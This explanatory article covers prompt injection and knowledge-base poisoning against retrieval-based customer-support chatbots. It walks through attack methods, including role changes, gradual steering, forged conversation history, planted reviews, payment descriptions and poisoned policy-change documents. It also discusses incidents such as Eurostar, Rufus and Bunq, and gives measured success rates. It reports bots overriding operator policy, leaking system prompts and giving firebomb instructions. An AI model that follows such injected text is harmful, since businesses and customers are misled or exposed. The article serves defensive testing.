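# Prompt injection testing and human fallback for customer support chatbots that answer from a company knowledge base

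## How a support chatbot answers from a knowledge base, and why outside text can steer it

A customer support chatbot can answer questions in ordinary language from a knowledge base, which is the company's own material, such as help articles, policies, product pages, and sometimes old support tickets or order records. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, writes the replies. Training doesn't give the model reliable knowledge of a particular shop's returns policy, so a common design adds a search step that fetches passages that seem to fit the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, somebody can update the chatbot's answers by editing one document, without retraining the model.

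People outside the company can also change the answers, because the model reads customers' messages and any outside writing that has got into the documents. If the model follows such text as if it were the company's own instruction, this is called prompt injection. Support bots also fail without an attack, when the search returns the wrong passage or the model misstates the right one. A customer who acts on bad refund advice loses money whether or not an attack caused it.

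### From a document to a reply

A hypothetical online shop sells shoes and outdoor clothing, and its returns bot answers from 500 documents. Staff wrote 460 of them (returns policy, delivery terms, sizing guides, warranty pages), and the other 40 are product pages that include customer reviews.

Before any customer arrives, software splits each document into chunks, which are passages of a paragraph or two that the system stores and retrieves as units. The shop's documents average four chunks each, for a total of 2,000. An embedding model, a separate and smaller model, then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. An index stores the vectors for searching.

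Now a customer asks whether she can send back boots that she has worn outside once. The embedding model turns her question into a vector q, and the search compares q with the vector c of each chunk. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The search keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. In this shop k = 3, so the search drops the other 1,997 chunks, and they cannot affect this answer. Suppose the three that remain are a paragraph of the returns policy, a passage about boot warranties, and a review in which another customer describes sending back the same boots. The score reflects similarity of subject, not who wrote a chunk or whether the policy in it is still in force.

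The software then pastes everything into one text. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions, which the customer does not see. These might tell the model to be polite, answer only about orders and returns, and promise nothing outside the policy. The three chunks follow, then the conversation, ending with the new question. If the system prompt is 400 words, each chunk 150 and the conversation 50, the model receives 900 words. Outsiders wrote 200 of those words, in the review and the customer's message.

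The model generates a reply, which a filter may check before it appears in the chat window. Alternatively, a member of staff takes over, for example when the documents do not adequately support an answer. This step is called handover.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the same path into six stages: sources, indexing, retrieval, context assembly, generation, and the response with any later repair. They divide it this way because an attacker can succeed by controlling one document at the start of the path, without touching the model or the customer's message.

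### The failed comparison with SQL injection

The pasting step matters most for security. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The stream contains the system prompt, retrieved documents and customer message, and no mechanism at run time separates the trusted parts from the rest.

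On 12 September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after another user, Riley Goodside, had shown that a line inside a text for translation could replace the translation task. Willison modelled the term on SQL injection, an older attack on programs that query databases using the language SQL. If a shop's order page builds its query by pasting in whatever the visitor types as an order number, a visitor can type database syntax there and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sets the structure of the command first and then passes the typed text separately as a value. The database engine can compare that value with its records but can never execute it.

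Willison hoped to fix prompt injection the way SQL injection is fixed, with a model that accepts instructions and data through separate inputs. A variant of GPT-3 already did this, but attacks through the data still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to the first post saying that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

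The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took longer to drop the analogy with SQL injection. It had suggested that prompt injection might be the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, calls the comparison dangerous. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that existing distinction. A language model only produces the next token from the text so far, so there is no underlying distinction to enforce.

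David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that has more authority than the person asking and is tricked into using it for that person's ends. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a business that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

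*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) presents prompt injection as the newest case of an old failure, in which one channel carries both control and data with no structural boundary between them. But it distinguishes prompt injection from SQL injection in much the same way as David C does. A parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar, but natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they occur. The two sources disagree mostly about what a web developer will infer from the word "injection", which David C worries will lead the developer to expect a patch. Their engineering conclusions are similar, as *Adaptive Evaluation* concludes that the separation has to come from outside the model and David C asks for safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

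### What labels can and cannot do

Chat models use special markers, called role tags, to separate the operator's text from the customer's and from the model's own output, and developers train the models to treat each part differently. However, the tags are part of the same stream of text that the model reads. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

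*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation of why the labels are weak. In ordinary training data, tag and style always go together: text under a user's tag also reads like something a user would write. To separate the two, the researchers wrapped identical passages of plain web text in each of five role tags. They then built probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activity, to detect which tag was present. Because only the tag varied, the probes could only pick up the tag. Using these probes, the researchers found that style and tag feed into the same internal features, and that style, which an outsider controls in their own text, overrides the tag when the two conflict.

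Willison, writing about this research, quotes its finding that rewording the attack texts to look less like what the model expects in a given role cut average attack success from 61% to 10%. A human reader would find the meaning unchanged. The researchers used their own dataset, and at least one case was a request for drug-making instructions, so the exact figures will not carry over to a returns bot. Still, the finding makes it hard to believe that labeling a retrieved chunk is enough to stop the model from following instructions inside it.

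It is unclear whether a better model could prevent prompt injection entirely. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into one vector space without an enforced separation between them. The result rules out only perfect prevention under that condition, and gives no rate at which attacks succeed against any actual bot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves the question open and lists the separation of instructions from data, "if attainable", among its research problems. It classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics and notes that attackers have tricked models even after fine-tuning on tag separators. In either case, a team launching a returns bot should design it on the assumption that some injected text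 will work.

### Two ways in

The earliest demonstrations were all direct injections, attacks that the user types into the chat. On 15 September 2022, three days after Willison's post, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3 that replied to mentions of remote work. Willison records that the public soon got it to disclose its initial instructions and make absurd threats. That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied the problem more systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, with customer-facing applications in mind. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the bot's task, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the bot to reveal its system prompt, and found that simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

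In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect injection, in which the attacker places the text in material that the bot later retrieves, often for somebody else. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on their own test applications. They also pointed out that poisoned input could expose systems that answer from a private store of documents to the same attack. In the returns bot, the obvious place for such text is a review on one of the 40 product pages. The reviewer never has to open the chat window, and, as Ahmed and colleagues stress, a single planted document can affect every customer whose question retrieves it.

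### Failures that look alike

Suppose the returns bot tells a customer she has 90 days to send back worn boots, when the policy allows 14 days and excludes worn goods. The cause may not be clear from the transcript alone.

A review may have contained a prompt injection, a passage telling the model to quote a longer return period. Or it may have stated as fact that the shop takes worn boots back for 90 days, in which case the model followed its system prompt by answering from the documents. If somebody planted that statement on purpose, this is poisoning with false facts, and a filter that looks for commands won't detect it because the statement contains no instruction. An honest reviewer who misremembers the policy can produce the same result. Knowledge base poisoning is the wider term for adding or altering documents to make the bot give false answers or follow planted instructions.

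The third possibility is that every document was correct and the bot made a mistake on its own, which no security control will prevent. The search may have returned the terms of an expired winter promotion, or the model may have blended two policies into one. Greshake and colleagues noted that the search chatbots of early 2023 were already making factual mistakes without any adversarial prompting.

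People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a habit Willison (2024) complained about in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. His definitions, which a blog page called *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by how the application works. Jailbreaking tries to get past the safety filters built into the model itself, as when a customer coaxes the returns bot into explaining how to make a weapon. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, and it can't happen unless the two are joined. For example, a customer might get the bot to drop the shop's returns policy.

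Sources define "prompt injection" differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely cited list of security risks for language model applications, includes jailbreaking and harmless input that accidentally triggers unexpected behaviour. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* calls jailbreaking a goal and prompt injection one method of reaching it. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance from March 2026, lists jailbreaking, prompt injection and the poisoning of RAG sources as three separate items. A product's published score against "prompt injection" may therefore rest largely on jailbreaks. Willison's narrower sense suits a support bot better, because the shop cannot retrain the model's safety behaviour but does decide which texts are joined together.

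### The attacker, and how to count successes

A test result means little unless the test defines the attacker. Ahmed and colleagues assume an outsider using a public chatbot, who cannot access the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or alter the model. The attacker does not know the system prompt, though probing may reveal parts of it. The attacker uses the ordinary chat interface, can make unlimited attempts, and can automate them. The attacker may also add text to the knowledge base through a legitimate channel, such as reviews, support tickets or web pages that the company indexes.

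That profile fits the invented shop well. It leaves out a dishonest employee who edits the returns policy and attacks whose wording is computed from the model's internals. Unlimited tries put the operator at a disadvantage, but nothing prevents them unless the shop sets a limit.

Ahmed and colleagues give this attacker three goals, each with a test for success:

- Override the instructions. The attempt succeeds if the bot measurably departs from the persona or policy in its system prompt.
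- Extract information. It succeeds if the reply contains word-for-word or nearly word-for-word pieces of the system prompt or of other private text in the model's input.
- Produce forbidden output. It succeeds if the reply sets off a flag under standard content moderation.

The last test is a poor fit for customer support. Ordinary content moderation would not flag a polite promise of a 90-day refund, yet that promise may cost the shop more than anything else the returns bot could say. A shop would have to write its own list of forbidden statements. The three goals also leave out attacks that make the bot useless. Xu and colleagues count these under availability, where planted text causes the bot to refuse legitimate questions. The shop's customers would then have to wait for staff.

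With the goal fixed, the attack success rate (ASR) is a simple fraction:

ASR = attack attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal / all attack attempts in the test

If testers make 200 attempts to get an unauthorised refund promise and 30 succeed, the ASR is 15%. A bot that refused everything would score 0%, so the figure needs a companion that captures the cost to ordinary customers. The false positive rate (FPR) of a filter is:

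FPR = harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags or blocks / all harmless messages in the test

Ahmed and colleagues tested their own three-layer defence on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B with 5,080 harmless and hostile samples. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 4.8%. Because the models are older and the developers evaluated their own defence, these figures are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast for a bot launched now.

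Taken at face value, an 11.3% success rate per attempt would give an attacker with ten independent tries about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.113)¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because some wordings fail every time and others nearly always work, but an attacker with unlimited tries can keep whatever works. If the returns bot receives 1,000 harmless messages and five attacks a day, a filter with a 4.8% false positive rate would stop about 48 of the harmless messages. Even if it also caught all five attacks, roughly nine out of ten of the messages it stopped would come from ordinary customers.

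## Attacks typed into the chat

Anyone who can open the chat window can attempt a direct injection, and most attempts take no technical skill. Sorting these attacks by what they get the model to treat as authoritative is more useful than sorting them by wording, which varies endlessly.

### What the model mistakes for authority

In an instruction override, the customer disguises a message as a new order from the operator. The customer might claim that the old rules have expired, or copy the layout of a system prompt. Developers train models to resist this with an instruction hierarchy, under which the system prompt should take priority over anything a customer types. If an override still works on the returns bot, the customer could get a written promise of a refund on boots worn for 90 days. In late 2023, according to Fast Company, a visitor told a Californian Chevrolet dealership's bot to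 agree with every statement, then got it to commit to selling a $76,000 Tahoe for one dollar.

A role change leaves the operator's rules in place but makes them seem not to apply. The customer might give the bot a character to play, or claim to be a store manager checking how exceptions work. The model treats the role as authority and writes whatever fits it. It can't check a job title, since managers and customers type into the same box. The returns bot might "approve" a late return for the supposed manager, or insult a rival shop in character.

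In an extraction attack, a customer tries to make the chatbot reveal text already in the model's input, either the system prompt or the retrieved chunks. The request may look like an ordinary one to repeat, summarise or translate something, and the model does not check whether the customer is entitled to see the text. The returns bot's system prompt might contain an unpublished rule, such as refunding orders under £15 without asking for the goods back, which a dishonest customer could exploit with no further injection. The shop's 500 documents are all public, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting them. But if somebody added old support tickets to the knowledge base, the same request could reveal another customer's address, provided the search had retrieved that ticket.

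Gradual steering takes several turns. A customer gets the bot to agree that loose stitching is a defect, then that wear doesn't matter when there is a defect, and then that the return period starts on the day she notices the defect. None of these messages looks like an attack, so a filter that reads them one at a time may pass them all. The attack relies on the conversation itself for authority, especially the bot's own earlier replies. The customer may end up with the same 90-day promise and a transcript that makes it look reasonable.

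An attack's success also depends on the channel that carries it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with outside tools), tests malicious instructions delivered by several routes. Instructions addressed to the agent in a group chat worked on every model tested, while those in emails succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. The paper attributes such gaps to systems implicitly treating some channels as carrying instructions. The same problem probably applies to a returns bot, because its chat window exists to carry requests, although the bot isn't an agent in a group chat.

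### How often the attacks work

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested direct injection in customer service. The benchmark has 100 attack scripts across ten kinds of service, each written to obtain a concession that the policy doesn't allow. Zhang ran them on five models. Two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the attacker, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

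After adjustment for the kind of service and the judge, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% on GPT-5, 14.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% on GPT-4o and 6.5% on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o but did clearly worse, so switching to a newer model may not make a shop's chatbot more secure.

The kind of service made an even bigger difference. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline bot, roughly 28% against the hotel front desk, and 13% to 17% against a group that included the shopping hotline. But each service had only about ten scripts, and the airline result could easily come from the way Zhang set up that one scenario, so it is weak evidence that airlines in general have the most vulnerable bots.

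Crude attacks succeeded least often, with a 10.2% success rate for the family that included telling the bot to ignore its instructions and 12.3% for role play. (Zhang calls the first family "instruction manipulation" in the method and "prompt leakage" in the results, so it is unclear how many of its attacks were extraction attempts.) The most effective technique, which succeeded 26.2% of the time, split a request into harmless-looking parts that the model then combined. So a team that tests its bot only with well-known override phrases is testing against some of the weaker attacks.

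These numbers are best treated as rough. Both judges were also among the models tested, and Zhang recommends checking such judges against a human-reviewed sample. The bots had no knowledge base. The benchmark scores only the first reply, so it can't measure gradual steering.

Success rates can be much higher in other set-ups. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) covers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions and files. An attack counted as successful if the GPT used a tool to do something its rules forbade. Three of the stronger direct techniques succeeded between 63% and 76% of the time. Typed attacks were less successful than instructions in outside content, which reached 92%, and poisoned knowledge files, which reached 95%. The researchers attribute these higher rates to weaker defences against text that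 doesn't come from the user. The study's rates can't be compared directly with Zhang's because the attacks had a different goal.

### Eurostar and the rewritten conversation

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each new input has to include the conversation so far. Either the company's server stores that conversation or the customer's browser sends it back each time. Hackaday's *Great Trains, Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) explains that Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, used the browser. If the server accepts the browser's copy without checking it, a technically able visitor can forge the bot's earlier replies instead of steering it gradually.

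Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, published its findings on the Eurostar bot on 22 December 2025 in a post called "Eurostar AI vulnerability: when a chatbot goes off the rails". Ross Donald, who runs its core testing team, had found four weaknesses:

- The server ran its safety check on the newest message only. A visitor could keep that message harmless and rewrite earlier ones to contain text the check would have blocked.
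- Prompt injection got the bot to reveal its system prompt.
- The system prompt told the model to write links in HTML, the code that web pages consist of, and the chat window displayed that code without cleaning it. A visitor could therefore make the bot's reply run a script in the visitor's own browser.
- The server accepted invented identifiers for conversations and messages, such as "1" or "hello".

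CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* describes the chatbot's design as sensible on paper, with a filter in front of the model, a check on replies and a unique identifier for each message. However, the server didn't consistently enforce any of these.

Pen Test Partners first reported the problems in mid-June through Eurostar's own disclosure process and heard nothing, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It followed up by email and later on LinkedIn. The testers say a Eurostar security executive eventually replied that continued attempts to draw attention to the issue could look like blackmail. Donald objected that blackmail requires a threat and nobody had made one. Reports differ on whether Eurostar fixed all the flaws. Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws* says Eurostar patched some of them, while City AM's *Eurostar’s new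 AI chatbot left customers exposed* describes them as fixed.

Eurostar told the press that customer data was never at risk, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. City AM reports that the company gave two reasons: the bot was not connected to customer accounts or internal platforms, and customer information was behind a login.

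### Was it a vulnerability?

Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* called the flaws critical. A developer who publishes as mldangelo argues that most of them were not vulnerabilities. He works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool that tests language models by attacking them, so he has a stake in how people classify such flaws but no obvious reason to play them down.

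He counts something as a vulnerability only if it crosses a security boundary and does demonstrable harm, for example by exposing another customer's booking or issuing a refund. He argues that getting past the safety check on a public help bot only lets a visitor steer the model with different text, which any language model allows. He doesn't think system prompts should count as secrets, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. He accepts that the HTML flaw is a real bug but rates its severity as low, because visitors could run the script only against themselves. It would become serious if the reply also appeared on a staff member's screen. The post didn't show that the identifiers gave access to anyone else's conversation. He also quotes Donald's admission that the issues "weren't desperately serious".

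He is right about customer data. Nothing published shows that anyone reached it, and Eurostar's statement fits the findings. But the testers didn't have permission to try to read other people's chats, as mldangelo himself notes, so the lack of a demonstrated breach can't show that the identifiers were safe. Similar flaws have done more damage elsewhere. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that researchers found an output flaw in Lenovo's support bot that allowed the theft of session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in.

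His argument about the safety check is weaker, because a rewritten conversation gives an attacker far more control than an ordinary message does. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, the add-ons that small businesses use to put a bot on their website. Eight of them, in use on about 8,000 sites, accepted a conversation from the browser without checking that it was genuine. The researchers then tried to extract the system prompt from 300 live sites that ran the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked 1% of the time. Forged messages tagged as the operator's worked 56% of the time, and those tagged as the bot's own worked 55% of the time.

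Kaya and colleagues also built a bot for a water-bottle shop and ran controlled tests on eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with ten runs per combination. They used three system prompts modelled on real ones: a permissive sales prompt, a stricter one that forbade unrelated tasks, and a third that also forbade coding. The attacker tried to extract the system prompt, get the bot to write Python code, or misuse a tool that alerts the company's staff.

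| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Success through an ordinary message | Success through a forged bot reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Permissive | 28% | 41% |
| | Stricter | 0% | 38% |
| | Stricter, no coding | 1% | 42% |
| Write Python code | Permissive | 10% | 59% |
| | Stricter | 0% | 38% |
| | Stricter, no coding | 0% | 15% |
| Misuse the alert tool | Permissive | 37% | 48% |
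| | Stricter | 38% | 67% |
| | Stricter, no coding | 37% | 71% |

A stricter system prompt stopped almost every ordinary message that asked for the prompt or for code. It stopped far fewer of the forged replies, so Eurostar's unchecked history was a real weakness. Each row reflects one attack wording, which the researchers picked from five candidates, and a determined attacker would try more. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better or worse.

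The stricter prompts did not help with the alert tool. The averages in those rows also combine very different results. All three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied with the ordinary message in every run, and the other seven models almost never did. If the returns bot could issue refunds as well as describe them, the choice of model might matter more than the system prompt.

An attacker often gains little from extracting the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues extracted 219 live system prompts and found that 76% were minor, non-sensitive variations on stock templates. This supports mldangelo's view that a prompt is a poor place for secrets and of little value to an attacker. Extraction is more serious when the operator has put discount codes or refund thresholds in the prompt.

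The Eurostar findings show that outsiders could bypass the bot's safety check and control what it wrote to them, because the server trusted the browser. They don't show that a leak occurred. This is a moderate engineering failure for a bot that only answers general questions, but it would be serious if the same bot had access to bookings.

### When the shop's bot does somebody's homework

Direct injection can also have the less dramatic effect of getting a bot to do work outside its job. The returns bot might debug a stranger's code instead of answering questions about boots, and the shop pays the model provider for every word. Operators clearly worry about this, as 97% of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted included an instruction to turn away questions outside the bot's job.

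The best-documented case is Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. In *Bad Rufus*, Dror and Lanyado (2024) say they began testing it after a post on 9 July 2024 showed it answering questions unrelated to shopping. Without any special prompting, it gave them instructions for making a firebomb. On another occasion, it refused to help find a T-shirt but listed places to buy acid. They also got its system prompt by asking a few simple questions. Both work for Lasso Security, which sells protection against such attacks. Fast Company wrongly dates the T-shirt example to late 2025 or early 2026. The firebomb answer is closer to jailbreaking, in Willison's sense, than to prompt injection.

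Newer reports are more mixed. In March 2026 a user posted that Rufus had solved a robotics modelling problem. Tom's Hardware then tried it for *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* and got an answer about two processor designs on the first attempt, though one reader pointed out that comparing processors is a reasonable question for a shop. The answer to a question about the AI bubble cut off abruptly, and the reporter's other attempts failed. It isn't clear which model was answering, since some users named Anthropic's Claude and others Amazon's own Nova.

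The evidence for the McDonald's story is much weaker. In spring 2026, posts claimed that the company's support bot would debug Python, and one summary said the story had 1.6 million views. Fast Company noticed that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. This denial isn't strong evidence either, because it is anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the investigation, but the people making the claim haven't offered anything better. Pignati (2026) still presents the story as fact in *McDonald's Chatbot*, a page on a security vendor's site with an October 2026 update.

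Chipotle's case is less clear. A nearly identical claim about its bot, Pepper, spread in March 2026. Sally Evans, a communications manager at the company, said that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that one developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how to reach the system behind Pepper from his own software, and another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to a coding tool and published the code. Gizmodo also reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to block this.

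Both sides could be partly right, since someone can fake a screenshot of something that really happens. But the broader denial is hard to reconcile with a working coding tool. Gizmodo's evidence is better than a screenshot because it includes named people, public code and a change by the company. However, Gizmodo doesn't describe an independent test, and the published code became much less useful as proof once Chipotle closed the route.

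A screenshot proves very little, because anyone can edit the text on a web page before capturing it. To be convincing, a claim needs a dated record of the traffic between the browser and the company's server, and an unconnected person must be able to reproduce the result. The request should also be plainly outside the bot's job, which the processor question was not. Confirmation from the company helps most. Some of this evidence exists for Rufus. Different people reported similar behaviour almost two years apart, and 0Din's *Ødin Secures the Future of AI Shopping* describes a separate filter bypass that Amazon fixed.

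### An official record: CVE-2026-4399

One loss-of-scope flaw is listed as CVE-2026-4399 in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. It affects Millie, a chatbot from the company 1millionbot. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, coordinated the flaw's publication on 31 March 2026. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026) explains that a user could get around the bot's restrictions with a certain kind of true-or-false question. The bot would then return prohibited information or do unrelated tasks at the expense of 1millionbot or its OpenAI account. INCIBE rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10.

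The same advisory includes a second flaw, CVE-2026-4400, which INCIBE rated lower, at 7.0. An attacker who had another user's conversation identifier could put it in a request and read that user's private chat. Nobody showed this harm in the Eurostar case. Most shops would surely rather pay for their chatbot to write Python code for a stranger than show one customer's complaint to another, so it is odd that this flaw scored lower than one that lets the bot go off topic.

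The official bodies also disagree about what CVE-2026-4399 could damage. INCIBE scored a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so information could leak but not change. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the reverse, according to the change log in CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026). INCIBE filed the flaw under a category for language model prompts, whereas NIST's *CVE-2026-4399*, the entry in the US database, puts it under ordinary command injection.

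INCIBE lists versions before 3.6.0 as affected and 3.6.0 as the fix, but MITRE's catalogue record, *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026), marks 3.6.0 as the affected version. An operator who relied only on MITRE's record could conclude that the repaired version was the vulnerable one.

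## Poisoned documents in the knowledge base

A typed attack normally affects one conversation, whereas a planted document stays in the index, where the search can retrieve it for later customers. The attacker has less control over a planted document, however. The model is certain to read a message typed into the chat window, but it will read a product review containing a false returns period only if the search retrieves that review.

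### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Much of the later research builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each document planted in the attack as having two parts. One part makes the search likely to return the document for a chosen question, and the other steers the model toward a chosen wrong answer. A planted chunk therefore has to be similar enough to the customer's question to enter the top k (the retrieval condition) and then change the answer (the generation condition).

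In the invented shop, k = 3. Suppose the best clean chunks for the question about worn boots score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74. A planted chunk that scores 0.80 takes second place and pushes out the chunk at 0.74. Any score above 0.74 would have been enough to reach the model, because the attacker only has to beat the lowest of the three.

Losing the third chunk can also do harm. If it was the paragraph that excludes worn goods, the model receives the false statement without the rule that contradicts it. Setting k to 4 would bring the paragraph back, but the attacker would then only need to beat the fourth-best score.

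In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested planted passages that did not match any particular question. These passages hardly ever reached the top five search results, and the attacker's answer appeared in at most 8% of replies. Planted text has very little effect if it doesn't match what customers ask.

An attack can also fail after the planted documents are retrieved. Jin and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on six public document collections, planting five documents per question and retrieving five (k = 5). On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document, nearly all the retrieved documents were planted and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection, 99% of the retrieved documents were planted but the attack succeeded only 28% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with strong prior knowledge may ignore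 planted text. This is unlikely to help a shop much, because the model has no reliable knowledge of the shop's returns policy that would contradict a false one.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

A planted chunk may contain no instruction, as with the false 90-day rule. Jin and colleagues measured how often a scan for commands misses such text by running two existing prompt injection detectors, DataSentinel and PromptGuard, on each planted document separately.

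DataSentinel missed 19% to 70% of the documents in five attacks that use explicit instructions. It missed 98% of the documents in the basic version of PoisonedRAG, which needs no instruction. PromptGuard caught nearly every explicit instruction but missed 36% of the PoisonedRAG documents. It also flagged 28% of harmless documents on average. At that rate it would flag about 560 of the shop's 2,000 chunks, and staff would soon stop checking the flagged ones.

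A command detector cannot catch false policy information, however it is adjusted, because a sentence that gives the returns period as 90 days reads the same whether it is true or false. Somebody has to compare it with the real policy or know who wrote it.

### How outside text gets in

A company may let outside text into its knowledge base through several routes:

- **Reviews.** The shop's 40 product pages include text that any customer can write.
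- **Support tickets.** If the company indexes resolved tickets as examples for the bot, the customer's words go in along with the employee's reply.
- **Forum comments.** Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report that a crawler can index community comments as company text, which the bot may then cite to customers.
- **Crawled pages.** A supplier's site may be fine on the day the shop approves it and different a month later.
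- **Staff accounts.** A dishonest employee, or someone with an employee's password, can edit the returns policy itself.
- **Records.** Payment descriptions, delivery notes and gift messages are fields that other people fill in, and a bot may fetch them to answer a question about an account.

A test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, shows how little an attack through records may require. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the test, which their security company, Blue41, carried out, in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, published on 29 April. The testers sent €0.02 to a target account and put the attack text in the payment description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the payment with the others and displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again.

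The retrieval condition was easy to meet here. A request for recent transactions presumably selects records by account and date, so any new payment would be retrieved whatever its wording. The attacker also chooses whose transaction history the text appears in, which someone posting a product review can't do.

Bunq's existing guardrails caught a crude injection with high confidence, but the successful text resembled an ordinary payment description and contained none of the familiar attack phrases. Blue41 discussed remedies with the bank, including withholding payment descriptions from the model when a question doesn't need them and restricting links in replies. Vissers and Van hamme say the fixes resolved the problem. Their report is a vendor's account of its own work. It describes a controlled demonstration without giving a success rate, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how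 reliably an attacker could have used it.

### How many planted documents an attack needs

Wang and colleagues reran PoisonedRAG with five planted passages per question and k = 5. The attack produced the attacker's answer 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. These high rates are not very surprising, because planted passages supporting the false answer filled between 88% and nearly 100% of the places in the model's input.

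An ordinary customer might plant one review, so tests with a single poisoned document are more relevant. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) put one PoisonedRAG document among ten retrieved documents, and the attack succeeded 32% to 61% of the time when the bot had no defence. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also limited PoisonedRAG to one document per question, with five documents retrieved, and it succeeded 22% to 46% of the time.

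Lu and colleagues then designed ToxicRAG, an attack that uses a single document to present the false answer as a recent change. In the document, the attacker acknowledges the previously accepted answer, invents a reason why it no longer holds, and claims outside support for the new one, but includes no instructions. This is a problem for customer support because policies really do change, and a notice of new terms looks normal.

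ToxicRAG succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three question sets and four small language models. Ranking first in the search did not matter much. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, PoisonedRAG got a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions and ToxicRAG for only 47%, yet ToxicRAG succeeded at least roughly twice as often as PoisonedRAG on every model. The wording of the planted documents probably explains much of the difference in success rates, though the test did not isolate the cause.

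The highest numbers come from unrealistically small knowledge bases. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted documents, one for each question, so more than 40% of the index was poisoned. Nearly half of the retrieved documents were planted, including some written for other questions, so the model often saw more than one planted document when answering a single question.

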